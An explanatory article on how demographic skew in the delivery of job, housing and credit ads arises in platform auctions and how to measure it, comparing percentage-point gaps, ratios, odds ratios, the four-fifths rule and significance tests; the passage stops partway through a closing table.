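# How much demographic skew in the delivery of job, housing and credit ads counts as harmful

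## How an ad for a job, a home or a loan reaches its viewers

Skew in ad delivery is a difference between the people who see an online ad and the people who could have seen it. Researchers and regulators worry about it most in ads for jobs, housing, credit, education and public benefits, known as opportunity ads, because people cannot apply for a job or a loan they never hear about. Suppose an employer advertises a warehouse job on Facebook and chooses an audience that is half men and half women. If 60 men see the ad for every 40 women, its delivery is skewed toward men.

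The employer did not ask for more men, and no engineer at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided that warehouse work suits men. Whether the gap is wrong anyway depends on how it arose, what counts as "seen", what the 60–40 split is compared with, and which legal concept of discrimination applies.

### Targeting and delivery

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides advertising on a platform into two phases, ad creation and ad delivery. During creation, the advertiser supplies the text, picture and link, sets a budget, and selects which users may see the ad (targeting). During delivery, the platform picks which of those users see the ad, and when.

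Advertisers can target users by attributes such as age, place or interests, upload a list of particular people's phone numbers or addresses, or ask the platform to find users who resemble the people on such a list. Early worries about discrimination centred on these tools. In 2016 ProPublica reporters bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later settled several lawsuits and stopped letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit target by age, gender or ZIP code.

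So the warehouse employer could not have ticked a box marked "men". That is why attention has moved to delivery, though the two phases overlap. When an employer asks for users who resemble its present staff, the platform's software works out the resemblance. The advertiser also picks the photograph, and the software then predicts who will respond to it. Employers also get limited information about an ad's results. At the time of the 2019 study, Facebook broke results down by age, gender and location but not by race, so an employer might notice a gap between men and women but had no way to notice one between Black and white users.

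### One auction, step by step

Delivery happens one ad slot at a time. A user scrolls through Facebook and comes to a place where an ad will appear. The platform gathers the ads whose audience includes that user, filters them through several ranking stages, and enters the survivors in an auction that takes place before the page finishes loading. Each ad gets a score, for which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give this formula:

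total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The advertiser bid is the price the advertiser would pay for the result it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this particular user is to produce that result. Multiplying the two gives the value to the advertiser of showing the ad once. If a click is worth $2 and has a 1.5 percent chance of happening, the showing is worth 3 cents. The quality score rates the ad's content, including its image and text. The ad with the highest total value wins the slot.

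In an invented example, the warehouse ad has a bid of $2 per click and a quality score worth 1 cent. The platform predicts a 1.5 percent chance that Daniel will click and a 1.2 percent chance that Maria will, so the ad's total value is 4.0 cents for Daniel and 3.4 cents for Maria. The strongest rival for either slot is a shoe ad with a total value of 3.7 cents, so Daniel sees the warehouse ad and Maria sees the shoe ad. Because each auction has only one winner, a difference of 0.3 percentage points in the predictions is enough to change which ad they see. Over thousands of users whose scores lie close to the rival's, such differences skew the audience towards men, even though nobody chose to target men.

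The same arithmetic produces a gap even if the platform expects Maria and Daniel to click equally often. If both have a 1.5 percent chance of clicking, the job ad scores 4.0 cents for each. If a cosmetics company that wants women customers then enters Maria's auction at 5 cents, the job ad loses that auction again, this time on price. A larger budget might let the employer win it, so two employers with identical ads and targeting can reach different audiences because one has less money.

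Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, name three main drivers of skew: predicted relevance, competition, and baseline engagement rates. Predicted relevance is the platform's guess about how a person will respond to an ad, which may rest on a stereotype. Competition comes from other advertisers, such as a cosmetics company, bidding for the same viewers. Baseline engagement rates may really differ between groups, for example if men on the platform click on warehouse ads more often than women do. Predicted relevance and baseline engagement both enter the auction through the estimated action rate, but they call for different remedies. Better data would correct a mistaken guess. Where the groups' habits really differ, a more accurate model would still send the ad mostly to men, and Corpus and Koenecke, citing work by Baumann and colleagues, point out that forcing equal delivery would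 then make the ad system perform worse even if its predictions were perfect. Performance here means clicks or other responses, though, and a click is weak evidence that a person could do the job.

In real auctions, platforms sometimes skip an ad that has just won an auction to reach the same user, and they spread an ad's budget over the campaign instead of spending it all in the first hour. Ali and colleagues found little documentation of exactly how platforms do this. Google's display auction works in a broadly similar way, ranking ads by bid, campaign goal and quality score, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*.

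The term "advertiser bid" is also a little misleading, because most advertisers set a budget and let the platform bid for each user on their behalf. On Meta's *Bidding* page, a guide for developers, the advertiser's choices are a bid strategy, a goal, a budget and a billing method. Imana and colleagues stress that Meta's machine-learning systems control every term in the formula, including the bid, and that the advertiser sees none of them. If anyone is responsible for the 60 to 40 split, it is probably not the warehouse employer.

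### Showings and people

An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. Reach is the number of different people who saw the ad at least once. The warehouse ad's split could be of either, and the two splits can differ widely. Suppose the ad had 100 impressions, 60 to men and 40 to women, and each man saw it once. If each woman also saw it once, the ad reached 60 men and 40 women. If instead ten women saw it four times each, the impressions would still divide 60 to 40, but 86 percent of the people reached would be men.

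Imana and colleagues give the extreme case of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times, which is perfectly balanced by impressions. They raise it because the 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice over housing ads measures balance by impressions. They recommend using reach, the number of different people who see the ad, instead. Ali and colleagues had already used reach to report the make-up of an ad's audience. Measuring impressions also has advantages. The auction allocates impressions, so a platform can adjust them as a campaign runs, and a second or third showing is worth something to a person who scrolled past the first. But if the concern is that some people never hear of an opportunity, reach is the closer measure.

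### The baseline

To call 60 men and 40 women lopsided, one needs a standard for what an even result would look like. That standard is the baseline: the group shares against which one compares the ad's actual audience. Skew is then the difference between a group's share of the actual audience and its share of the baseline. If the baseline is half men, the warehouse ad has a skew of ten percentage points towards men. (Percentage points of audience share are only one way to express such a gap.)

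The usual baseline is the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and could have been shown the ad. Engineers at Meta defend this choice in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the system the company built for its housing ads. They argue that the ranking software does not influence the eligible audience, that Meta's policies already limit discriminatory targeting in these categories, and that the ads stay reasonably relevant because the targeting still reflects what the advertiser wants. They grant that a baseline could come from elsewhere, such as a reference population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment.

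The eligible audience can be defined in more than one way. Under the settlement, Meta weights each eligible user by the number of ads of any kind that the user saw in the previous thirty days. If 1,000 eligible men saw 20 ads each and 1,000 eligible women saw 30 each, the audience is 50 percent women by headcount but 60 percent women when weighted by ads seen. The weighting doubles the skew of the warehouse ad from ten points to twenty, even though the same people saw it. Outsiders can only estimate the weighted figure. Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of men and women and of Black and white people, and estimated the resulting baseline at about 45 percent men and 42 percent Black. They attribute the imbalance to differences in how often names on the lists matched real accounts.

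Other baselines change the answer more. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for people who own or want to start a business. The agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally, in proportion to the state's population, because it was trying to avoid widening the gap in business ownership. Women owned 39 percent of US businesses in 2023, by the Census Bureau's count, so an audience with 39 percent women would match existing owners but fall eleven percentage points short of the agency's target.

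Each of these choices involves a moral judgement. Using the eligible audience as the baseline means accepting the advertiser's targeting as legitimate. If an employer uploads a list that is 90 percent men and the platform delivers the ad to an audience that is 90 percent men, the measured skew is zero. Using people already qualified for the work means accepting the present distribution of qualifications, including any effects of past exclusion. Using the general population avoids building in those effects, but meeting that standard means showing the ad to many people who cannot or would not take the job, and somebody has to pay for those showings.

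Timmaraju and colleagues encounter the same issue in mathematical terms. Two standard definitions of fairness in machine learning are equal opportunity, under which people who qualify for a good outcome have the same chance of getting it whatever their group, and demographic parity, under which each group gets the outcome at the same rate regardless of qualification. Delivery that mirrors the eligible audience satisfies equal opportunity if the advertiser's targeting is treated as a test of who qualifies. If the targeting is treated as a rough guide to who might be interested, the same delivery satisfies only demographic parity. For a warehouse job aimed at all adults within 30 miles, the second reading seems more accurate, since living nearby says little about whether a person can do the work.

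### What the law means by discrimination

Direct discrimination, or disparate treatment in American law, is treating a person worse because of sex, race or another protected characteristic, as when a landlord excludes Black users from an ad. Disparate impact, also an American term, is when a neutral practice burdens a protected group without adequate justification, and a claimant does not have to prove intent. European law calls the equivalent wrong indirect discrimination and allows the neutral practice only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

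On the facts given, the warehouse ad looks like a case for the second kind of claim, because nobody gave an instruction to treat women differently, and lawyers who want to prove direct discrimination usually look for one. One could still argue that the platform treated Maria differently because she is a woman, if the software scored her lower for behaviour that correlates with sex.

A shoe ad could reach an audience that is 90 percent women without raising much legal concern. Ads for jobs, housing and credit are treated differently because these goods affect so much else in a person's life, and because employers, landlords and lenders once excluded people openly, often in the ads themselves. American newspapers ran separate help-wanted columns for men and women into the late 1960s and beyond. US law now forbids job and housing ads that state a preference by race or sex, and federal credit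 rules restrict advertising statements that could discourage applicants. These rules cover an ad's content, so a neutrally worded ad that the auction shows mostly to men doesn't break them on its face. A complaint about delivery therefore relies heavily on disparate impact. Corpus and Koenecke treat public-service ads, such as the state agency's, as outside anti-discrimination law.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Ali and colleagues suggested that Facebook's role in choosing who sees an ad might make it harder for a platform to claim to be a neutral publisher.

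Disparate impact liability is now contested in the United States. It is most secure in employment, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. In housing it rests on *Inclusive Communities*, a 5–4 Supreme Court decision from 2015 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule*, 2026). In Executive Order 14281, President Trump told federal agencies to eliminate this form of liability as far as they can, arguing that the law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not outcomes". In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to rescind its disparate impact regulations (Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). The Supreme Court's ruling would still stand, but courts would have to apply it without HUD's test (Lehman, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for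 Housing Justice*, 2026).

The law has changed most for credit. A rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, declares that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. It took effect on July 21, 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association sued on October 29 to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reported for the National Consumer Law Center in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying that federal and state civil-rights protections in housing, lending and employment remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them,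 according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

For the warehouse ad, these disputes determine whether the size of the gap matters. If a claimant must prove intent, a split of 60 to 40, or even 90 to 10, is at most a clue. If effects count, someone has to decide how large the gap must be and what units to measure it in.

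## Percentage-point gaps and relative likelihood, compared on the same audience

Suppose the warehouse employer's targeting covers one million men and one million women, and the ad reaches 12,000 of the men and 8,000 of the women. Men are then 60 percent of the people reached and women 40 percent, as before. The exposure rate, the fraction of a group's eligible members who see the ad, is 1.2 percent for men and 0.8 percent for women.

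Using the same 20,000 viewers, someone can truthfully make the gap look large or small. It looks large if they say that it is 20 percentage points, or that men are 50 percent more likely than women to see the ad. It looks small if they say that it is 0.4 percentage points, or that about 99 percent of both sexes never saw the ad.

### Six ways to state one gap

The 20-point gap is the difference between the two groups' shares of the audience, 60% minus 40%. The skew from the baseline is half that, 10 points. To balance the audience, the platform would have to replace a tenth of the ad's viewers, 2,000 of 20,000, with people of the other sex. With two groups, the 10-point skew also equals the "variance" that Meta's housing-ad settlement limits. Corpus and Koenecke express the same information as the male share of impressions, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 is parity. The warehouse ad would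 score 0.6 if everybody saw it once.

Audience shares describe who saw the ad, but a person's chance of seeing it also depends on how many people were eligible. The ad reaches 12 of every 1,000 eligible men and 8 of every 1,000 eligible women. The difference between these exposure rates, 0.4 percentage points, is how much a woman's chance of seeing the ad would rise if it equaled a man's.

Relative likelihood is one group's exposure rate divided by the other's. Here it is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 0.67, so women are two-thirds as likely as men to see the ad. Dividing the other way gives 1.5, so men are 50 percent more likely than women to see it. The choice of numerator matters because "a third less likely" sounds milder than "50 percent more likely", though both describe the same delivery.

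Counting the people who missed the ad instead gives 98.8 percent of the men and 99.2 percent of the women. The difference is still 0.4 points, but the ratio is now 0.996, so the relative gap has almost vanished. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses*, a paper on environmental regulation, points out that for any yes-or-no outcome, relative inequality depends on whether one counts its presence or its absence. It advises decision-makers to stick to one definition when they compare options. Both counts are arithmetically valid, but for opportunity ads there is a good reason to count viewers. Almost everybody misses almost every ad, so the ratio of misses would be 0.98 even if all 20,000 viewers were men.

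The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so a man's odds of seeing the ad are 0.012 ÷ 0.988 and a woman's are 0.008 ÷ 0.992. Dividing the woman's odds by the man's gives 0.66. Counting non-viewers instead just turns the figure upside down, to 1.51, and the disparity stays the same size. Logistic regression, a common way to adjust for other differences between groups, also produces odds ratios, which is why they turn up in discrimination research. The trouble is that people read them as relative likelihoods. That does little damage when the event is rare, but a lot when it is common, as a much larger campaign with the same 60–40 audience shows:

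| Measure | 12,000 men and 8,000 women reached | 600,000 men and 400,000 women reached |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between audience shares | 20 points | 20 points |
| Women's shortfall from the baseline | 10 points | 10 points |
| Gap between exposure rates | 0.4 points | 20 points |
| Women's likelihood of seeing the ad, relative to men's | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Women's likelihood of missing the ad, relative to men's | 1.004 | 1.5 |
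| Odds ratio for seeing the ad (women to men) | 0.66 | 0.44 |

In the large campaign, women were two-thirds as likely as men to see the ad, but anyone who mistook the odds ratio for a relative likelihood would conclude that they were less than half as likely.

A gap of 0.4 percentage points is arguably trivial for one ad, since 996 of every 1,000 women would have had the same result under the men's rate. Across many ads, though, it can add up to a large gap in whether people hear of any opening at all. Suppose 100 employers each run an ad that reaches 1.2 percent of men and 0.8 percent of women, and that seeing one ad doesn't affect the chance of seeing another. A man then has a 70 percent chance of seeing at least one ad, and a woman a 55 percent chance. The gap has grown from 0.4 points to 15, while the relative likelihood has moved closer to parity, from 0.67 to 0.79. Real exposures are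 probably not independent, because a person who gets one job ad may well get more, so the exact figures are only illustrative.

### Converting shares into relative likelihood

An auditor who knows only the audience shares can work out the relative likelihood without knowing how many people saw the ad. Let N be the number of eligible people and R the number reached. A group makes up a fraction e of the eligible audience and a fraction d of the people reached. It therefore has eN eligible members, of whom dR saw the ad, and its exposure rate is dR ÷ eN. By the same reasoning everyone else's exposure rate is (1 − d)R ÷ (1 − e)N. Dividing the group's rate by everyone else's cancels both R and N, which leaves:

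relative likelihood = [d ÷ (1 − d)] ÷ [e ÷ (1 − e)]

For women in the warehouse example, the formula gives (0.4 ÷ 0.6) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.5), or 0.67. This is an odds ratio, but the odds are those of a viewer being a woman, and the result is exactly women's likelihood of seeing the ad relative to men's. Both campaigns above have a ratio of 0.67 because R and N cancel. The gap between exposure rates does depend on R and N, so it can't be calculated from shares alone. To compare any two groups out of several, one divides each group's delivered share by its eligible share and then divides one result by the other.

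Solving the formula for the delivered share d at which a group reaches a chosen ratio r gives d = re ÷ (1 − e + re). The obvious ratio to try is 0.8, the threshold in the US four-fifths rule.

| Group's share of the eligible audience | Delivered share at which relative likelihood is 0.8 | Relative likelihood after a 5-point shortfall | Relative likelihood after a 10-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
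| 50 percent | 44.4 percent | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 20 percent | 16.7 percent | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 10 percent | 8.2 percent | 0.47 | 0 |

A group that is half the audience can fall 5 points short and stay above 0.8. A group that is a fifth of the audience cannot, and it drops below 0.8 once it is a little more than 3 points short. For a group that is a tenth of the audience, a 10-point shortfall means that none of its members saw the ad. So a fixed limit in points is much harsher on small groups. (Large majorities can have low ratios too. A group that falls from 80 percent to 70 percent has a relative likelihood of 0.58, mostly because everyone else's exposure rate has gone up by half. Its own members have lost only an eighth of their viewers.)

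The ratio should compare women's exposure rate with men's, and on that measure the warehouse ad falls well below the four-fifths threshold. An easy mistake is to divide women's share of the ad's audience (40 percent) by their share of the eligible audience (50 percent). That gives 0.8, exactly the threshold, but it compares women's exposure rate with the 1.0 percent average for all eligible people.

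Percentage-point gaps still have some merit, because they reflect how many people miss out. In an audience of 20,000, a 10-point shortfall means 2,000 fewer viewers, whether the group is women, who make up half of the eligible audience, or a smaller group that makes up a fifth of it. If every person who misses out counts equally, the two shortfalls are equally bad. But the number of women would fall by a fifth, from 10,000 to 8,000, while the number from the smaller group would fall by half, from 4,000 to 2,000.

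Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, describe a similar problem with life expectancy. Between 1969–73 and 1999–2003, inequality among US counties rose by 21.2 percent on a measure that counts every county equally and fell by 10.4 percent on one that weights counties by population. They write that if equality between groups matters, one can ask why a group's size should make a difference. But it also seems odd to count each resident of a small Vermont county 500 times as heavily as each resident of Los Angeles County.

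For ads, the better measure probably depends on the decision. A public agency deciding where to spend money has reason to consider the number of people affected. Someone asking whether a platform treats a small minority fairly should look at each member's chance of seeing the ad, because a limit set in percentage points could accept an ad that no one in the minority saw.

### The dispute in public health

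Health researchers have argued for years about whether to use absolute or relative measures to judge if gaps between groups are widening or narrowing. Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie warn in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* that it is easy to pick the measure that best supports a conclusion already chosen.

Prostate cancer is the clearest example of the ratio and the difference moving in opposite directions. From 1990 to 2005 the US death rate from the disease fell by 30.8 percent for Black men and 36.4 percent for white men. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 2.18 to 2.38, which Harper and colleagues count as a 16 percent increase in inequality, while the difference between the rates fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000, a 26 percent decrease. They then imagine a treatment that cuts the white rate to 1.0 and the Black rate to 2.2. Almost nobody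 would die of the disease, yet the ratio would be 2.2, about the same as in 1990. They argue that judging progress by the ratio alone means adopting the "very strict egalitarian position" that equality matters regardless of how well off anyone is.

That argument changes when applied to job ads, because death is a harm and seeing an opportunity is a benefit. Suppose the employer triples the budget and reaches 36,000 men and 24,000 women. The ratio stays at 0.67, but the gap between exposure rates triples to 1.2 points, so inequality has worsened by that measure even though 16,000 more women have heard of the job. Now suppose that, instead of the budget increasing, the platform stops showing the ad to 4,000 of the men. The gap falls to zero and the ratio rises to 1, but no woman is better off. To find out whether more women learn of the job, one has to look at the women's exposure rate itself,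 because neither comparison measures it.

Asada (2010), in *On the choice of absolute or relative inequality measures*, replied that Harper and colleagues had misdescribed the choice. A researcher studying one population can use either an absolute or a relative measure while caring only about inequality. Across several populations, almost any real comparison will depend on how well off each group is, whichever measure the researcher picks. This distinction fits ads fairly well. For one ad with fixed exposure rates, the ratio and the point gap describe the same inequality. The disagreement between them becomes serious when someone ranks ads of different sizes or compares one advertiser's results over time.

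James Scanlan, a lawyer who has written about the problem since 1987, thinks both kinds of measure are unsound. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan 2014) starts with a test that 20 percent of an advantaged group and 37 percent of a disadvantaged group fail, so the disadvantaged group's failure rate is 1.85 times the other's. If the examiner lowers the pass mark so that the failure rates drop to 5 and 13 percent, the ratio of failure rates rises to 2.60 and the ratio of pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09, even though the groups themselves haven't changed. Scanlan's general rule is that the rarer an outcome is, the larger the relative difference in experiencing it tends to be, and the smaller the relative difference in avoiding it.

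Point gaps move as well. They tend to grow as a rare outcome becomes more common and to shrink as a common one becomes more common still. Scanlan illustrates this with four imaginary employers:

| Employer | Hire rate, advantaged group | Hire rate, disadvantaged group | Rank by hiring ratio | Rank by rejection ratio | Rank by point gap | Rank by odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 percent | 9 percent | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
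| B | 40 percent | 22.6 percent | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 70 percent | 51 percent | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 80 percent | 63.4 percent | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A rank of 1 marks the largest disparity. Scanlan generated all four rows by assuming that the two groups' scores follow bell curves whose averages lie half a standard deviation apart. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.) The employers differ only in the cutoff score they set. On this view, it would be absurd to call A the most biased in hiring and D the most biased in rejecting, or to say that choosing between those rankings is a value judgement, because there is one underlying fact about how strongly the groups' circumstances differ. Scanlan would estimate it by working backwards from the two groups' rates to the distance between the bell curves.

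For the warehouse ad, that distance is about 0.15 standard deviations. If the employer spent enough to reach 20 percent of the men and the distance stayed the same, 16 percent of the women would see the ad. The relative likelihood would rise from 0.67 to 0.80, while the gap between exposure rates would grow from 0.4 points to 4. An employer could therefore bring an ad up to the four-fifths line by buying more of it, even if the platform's predictions about men and women didn't change.

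The model is not far-fetched for an auction, where users have scores and a rival bid sets the bar. But nobody knows that the scores follow bell curves, and Scanlan concedes that this is rarely certain in other fields either. Rival bids also differ between men and women, so the two groups may face different bars. More fundamentally, Scanlan wants to know how strong the forces behind a gap are, while a regulator may want to know how much women lose from the delivery, whatever caused it. Scanlan's question is the right one for detecting bias, and there the criticism of the standard measures is hard to answer. But the same forces can make women lose very little in one campaign and a great deal in another, and more than one figure can accurately describe the loss.

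Real data follow Scanlan's rule only loosely. Eikemo, Skalická and Avendano (2009), in *Variations in relative health inequalities*, tested it on European surveys and death records, comparing people with more and less education. Across groups from 23 countries, the ratio for reporting poor health tended to be lower where poor health was more common, but the correlation was only −0.22. It reached −0.67 among groups in which at least half the people reported poor health, and there was no correlation below that level. Results for mortality were similar, with a stronger correlation where death rates were high. Exposure to a single ad is far below 50 percent, so budget may affect the ratio less than the bell-curve calculation suggests, though we can't establish how an ad auction behaves from health data.

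In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) compared child deaths, immunisation and maternity care among rich and poor families in 43 developing countries. Ratios were higher where the overall level of an outcome was low, and percentage-point gaps were largest at middling levels. Part of this pattern comes from a mathematical limit on ratios. If 60 percent of one group sees an ad, no other group can be more than 1.67 times as likely to see it, whereas at 1 percent the limit is 100 times. Eikemo and colleagues recommend reading ratios alongside absolute gaps and overall rates. That seems right for ads as well, and an auditor would need to report only two more numbers.

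### The choice in fairness audits

Computer scientists who test algorithms for unfairness have mostly used differences rather than ratios. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) asked five teams that had published at a leading fairness conference why they had used the difference, and all five said it was because earlier papers had used it.

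Yeh and colleagues show that the relative gap (1 minus the ratio of the lower rate to the higher) equals the difference divided by the higher rate. For the warehouse ad this is 0.4 ÷ 1.2, or 0.33. No rate can exceed 100 percent, so the relative gap is at least as large as the difference, and limiting the relative gap also limits the difference. But a limit on the difference does little to limit the ratio when both rates are small. Yeh and colleagues recommend using the ratio for rates near zero and reporting both figures wherever an algorithm's designers have used the difference. The choice between the two measures hardly matters when all the rates lie in a narrow band well above zero.

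One common convention treats a difference between groups of less than 0.1, or 10 percentage points, as acceptable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses this threshold but stresses that it is a research convention, not a legal standard. The threshold would be useless for ad exposure rates, which are nearly always close to zero. An ad seen by 20,000 of 1 million men and by no women would have a difference of 2 points and pass, as would any ad that reached less than a tenth of each group. The threshold makes more sense for audience shares, though small groups are a problem there.

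*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) argues for the ratio in general. Rates of 51 and 50 percent differ by one point, as do rates of 2 and 1 percent, but in the second pair one group bears twice the risk. The paper acknowledges that ratios mislead when both rates are negligible, because tiny fluctuations can then dominate. It therefore proposes dividing by the lower rate or a fixed floor, whichever is larger. For the warehouse ad, a floor of 1 percent would reduce men's advantage from 1.5 to 1.2, and a floor of 5 percent would eliminate it.

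Than considers costs such as errors, where a floor on the rate makes sense because a low rate for both groups means that few people are harmed. A low exposure rate for an ad means only that the campaign was small relative to its eligible audience. With 12,000 men and 8,000 women reached, the rates are tiny, but the gap is not the chance result of a few clicks. A floor on the number of people reached would probably suit ads better than a floor on the rate.

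*Beyond Internal Data* (2025), a paper on estimating fairness from incomplete records, also points out that when rates are small, a slight shift in them can move their ratio a lot. If an auditor underestimated women's exposure to the warehouse ad by 0.1 percentage points, the true ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.67. In the larger campaign, with rates of 60 and 40 percent, the same mistake would change the ratio by less than 0.002. This sensitivity to error matters most for race, which outsiders usually have to infer.

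New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, requires audits to report a ratio of selection rates. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes a practical advantage of the ratio: an auditor can calculate it without knowing which candidates would have done the job well. But the paper calls the ratio misleading as the only test of fairness, because equal selection rates do not show that the tool judged anyone's qualifications accurately. This fair criticism would apply equally to a percentage-point gap.

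The choice of measure also affects what an advertiser has to do. Nasr and Tschantz (2019), in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, design bidding rules for employers who want to keep a job ad balanced without the platform's help. Their absolute rule never lets the number of showings to men and to women differ by more than a fixed number, K. Their relative rule, modeled on the four-fifths rule, limits the ratio instead. An absolute limit becomes stricter in relative terms as a campaign grows. With K set at 100, an ad could go to 100 men before any woman saw it, but by 20,000 showings the split could be no wider than 10,050 to 9,950.

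They also show that, under the balance rule, an employer can profit by bidding more than a showing is worth to it. In their example, an employer values each showing at 20, rivals bid about 21 for women and 5 for men, and K is 1. Three auctions follow, for a woman and then two men. If the employer bids 20 each time, it loses the auction for the woman, makes 15 on the first man and has to skip the second. If it bids 22 for the woman, it loses 1 on her but can then show the ad to both men, for a total profit of 29. Without the rule it would have made 30. The example assumes that the employer knows which auctions are coming, but real advertisers do not.

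None of this settles how large a gap is too large. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) have the auditor choose a tolerance in advance and test whether the evidence puts the disparity above it. The auditor calculates a lower bound, the smallest disparity the data can plausibly support. A bound above the tolerance certifies a violation, while one between zero and the tolerance shows that a disparity exists but not that it is unacceptable. Many other fairness tests check only whether the disparity is exactly zero, which it almost never is.

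They define disparity as a difference, in the simplest case between one group's rate and the overall rate. For women and the warehouse ad, that is a shortfall of 0.2 percentage points (0.8 percent against 1.0 percent). They also say an audit needs different settings for formal findings, where a false accusation does serious harm, than for early screening, where missing a problem is worse. But the legal or ethical context, not the statistics, has to determine how much disparity to tolerate. The warehouse employer would pass a limit of half a percentage point on the difference in exposure rates but fail a minimum ratio of 0.8.

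## The four-fifths rule and significance tests in US law

The minimum ratio of 0.8 comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court held that such requirements could violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

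But nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so officials needed a way to decide which differences to look into. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out the four-fifths rule in one paragraph.

### A rule of thumb for investigators

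A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants an employer selects. The agencies compare each group with whichever group did best, and they generally see evidence of "adverse impact" when a group's rate falls below four-fifths of that top rate. In one of their examples, an employer hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by 60 gives 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. The Hispanic rate is exactly four-fifths of the white rate, so only the American Indian rate is low enough to count as evidence of adverse impact.

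The rule has exceptions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on only a few people, or if a special recruiting drive has made the applicant pool unusual. A ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying.

In the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the agencies described the rule as a practical way to keep enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition. They also denied that it allowed up to 20 percent discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 lets an investigator draw an initial inference and ask for more information, but a ratio above 0.8 does not clear an employer.

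Employers normally check only groups that make up at least 2 percent of the local labor force or of the applicants. They compare the sexes and the races separately, which can miss the exclusion of a subgroup such as Black women. For example, if an ad's eligible audience were divided equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women, a platform could show the ad only to white women and Black men, in equal numbers, and score a perfect 1.0 on both comparisons. The agencies added that the apparent exclusion of such a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

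### Two or three standard deviations

Judges have tended to ask instead whether chance could have produced a gap. If an employer makes n selections at random from a pool in which a group's share is p, the expected number from that group is n × p. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance between the actual and expected numbers, is √(n × p × (1 − p)). Random selection produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about one time in 22, and more than three about one time in 370.

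The benchmark for statistical significance comes from a footnote in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about grand juries in a Texas county. The Court wrote that for large samples a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" between the expected and actual numbers would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. The county's population was 79 percent Mexican American, but of the 870 people officials had summoned over 11 years, 339 were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was roughly 29 standard deviations.

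A few months later, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Court applied the test to a suburban St. Louis school district that had hired 15 Black teachers among 405 over two years. Black teachers made up 15.4 percent of all teachers in the area, which implied about 62 hires and a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. Excluding the city of St. Louis lowered the Black share to 5.7 percent, the expected number of hires to 23, and the shortfall to less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back to determine which baseline was right. The baseline can also matter more than the test when measuring skew in ad delivery.

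*Castaneda* was about the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and in *Hazelwood* the government alleged intentional discrimination, so neither case involved disparate impact. Courts later used the benchmark in disparate-impact cases too, and they now give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022).

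### Where the tests disagree

The table shows the results of both tests for ads whose eligible audience is half men and half women, so the ratio is women's share of impressions divided by men's.

| Split, men to women | Impressions | Ratio | Standard deviations from an even split | Below four-fifths? | More than two standard deviations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 20,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 | No | Yes |
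| 55–45 | 300 | 0.82 | 1.7 | No | No |
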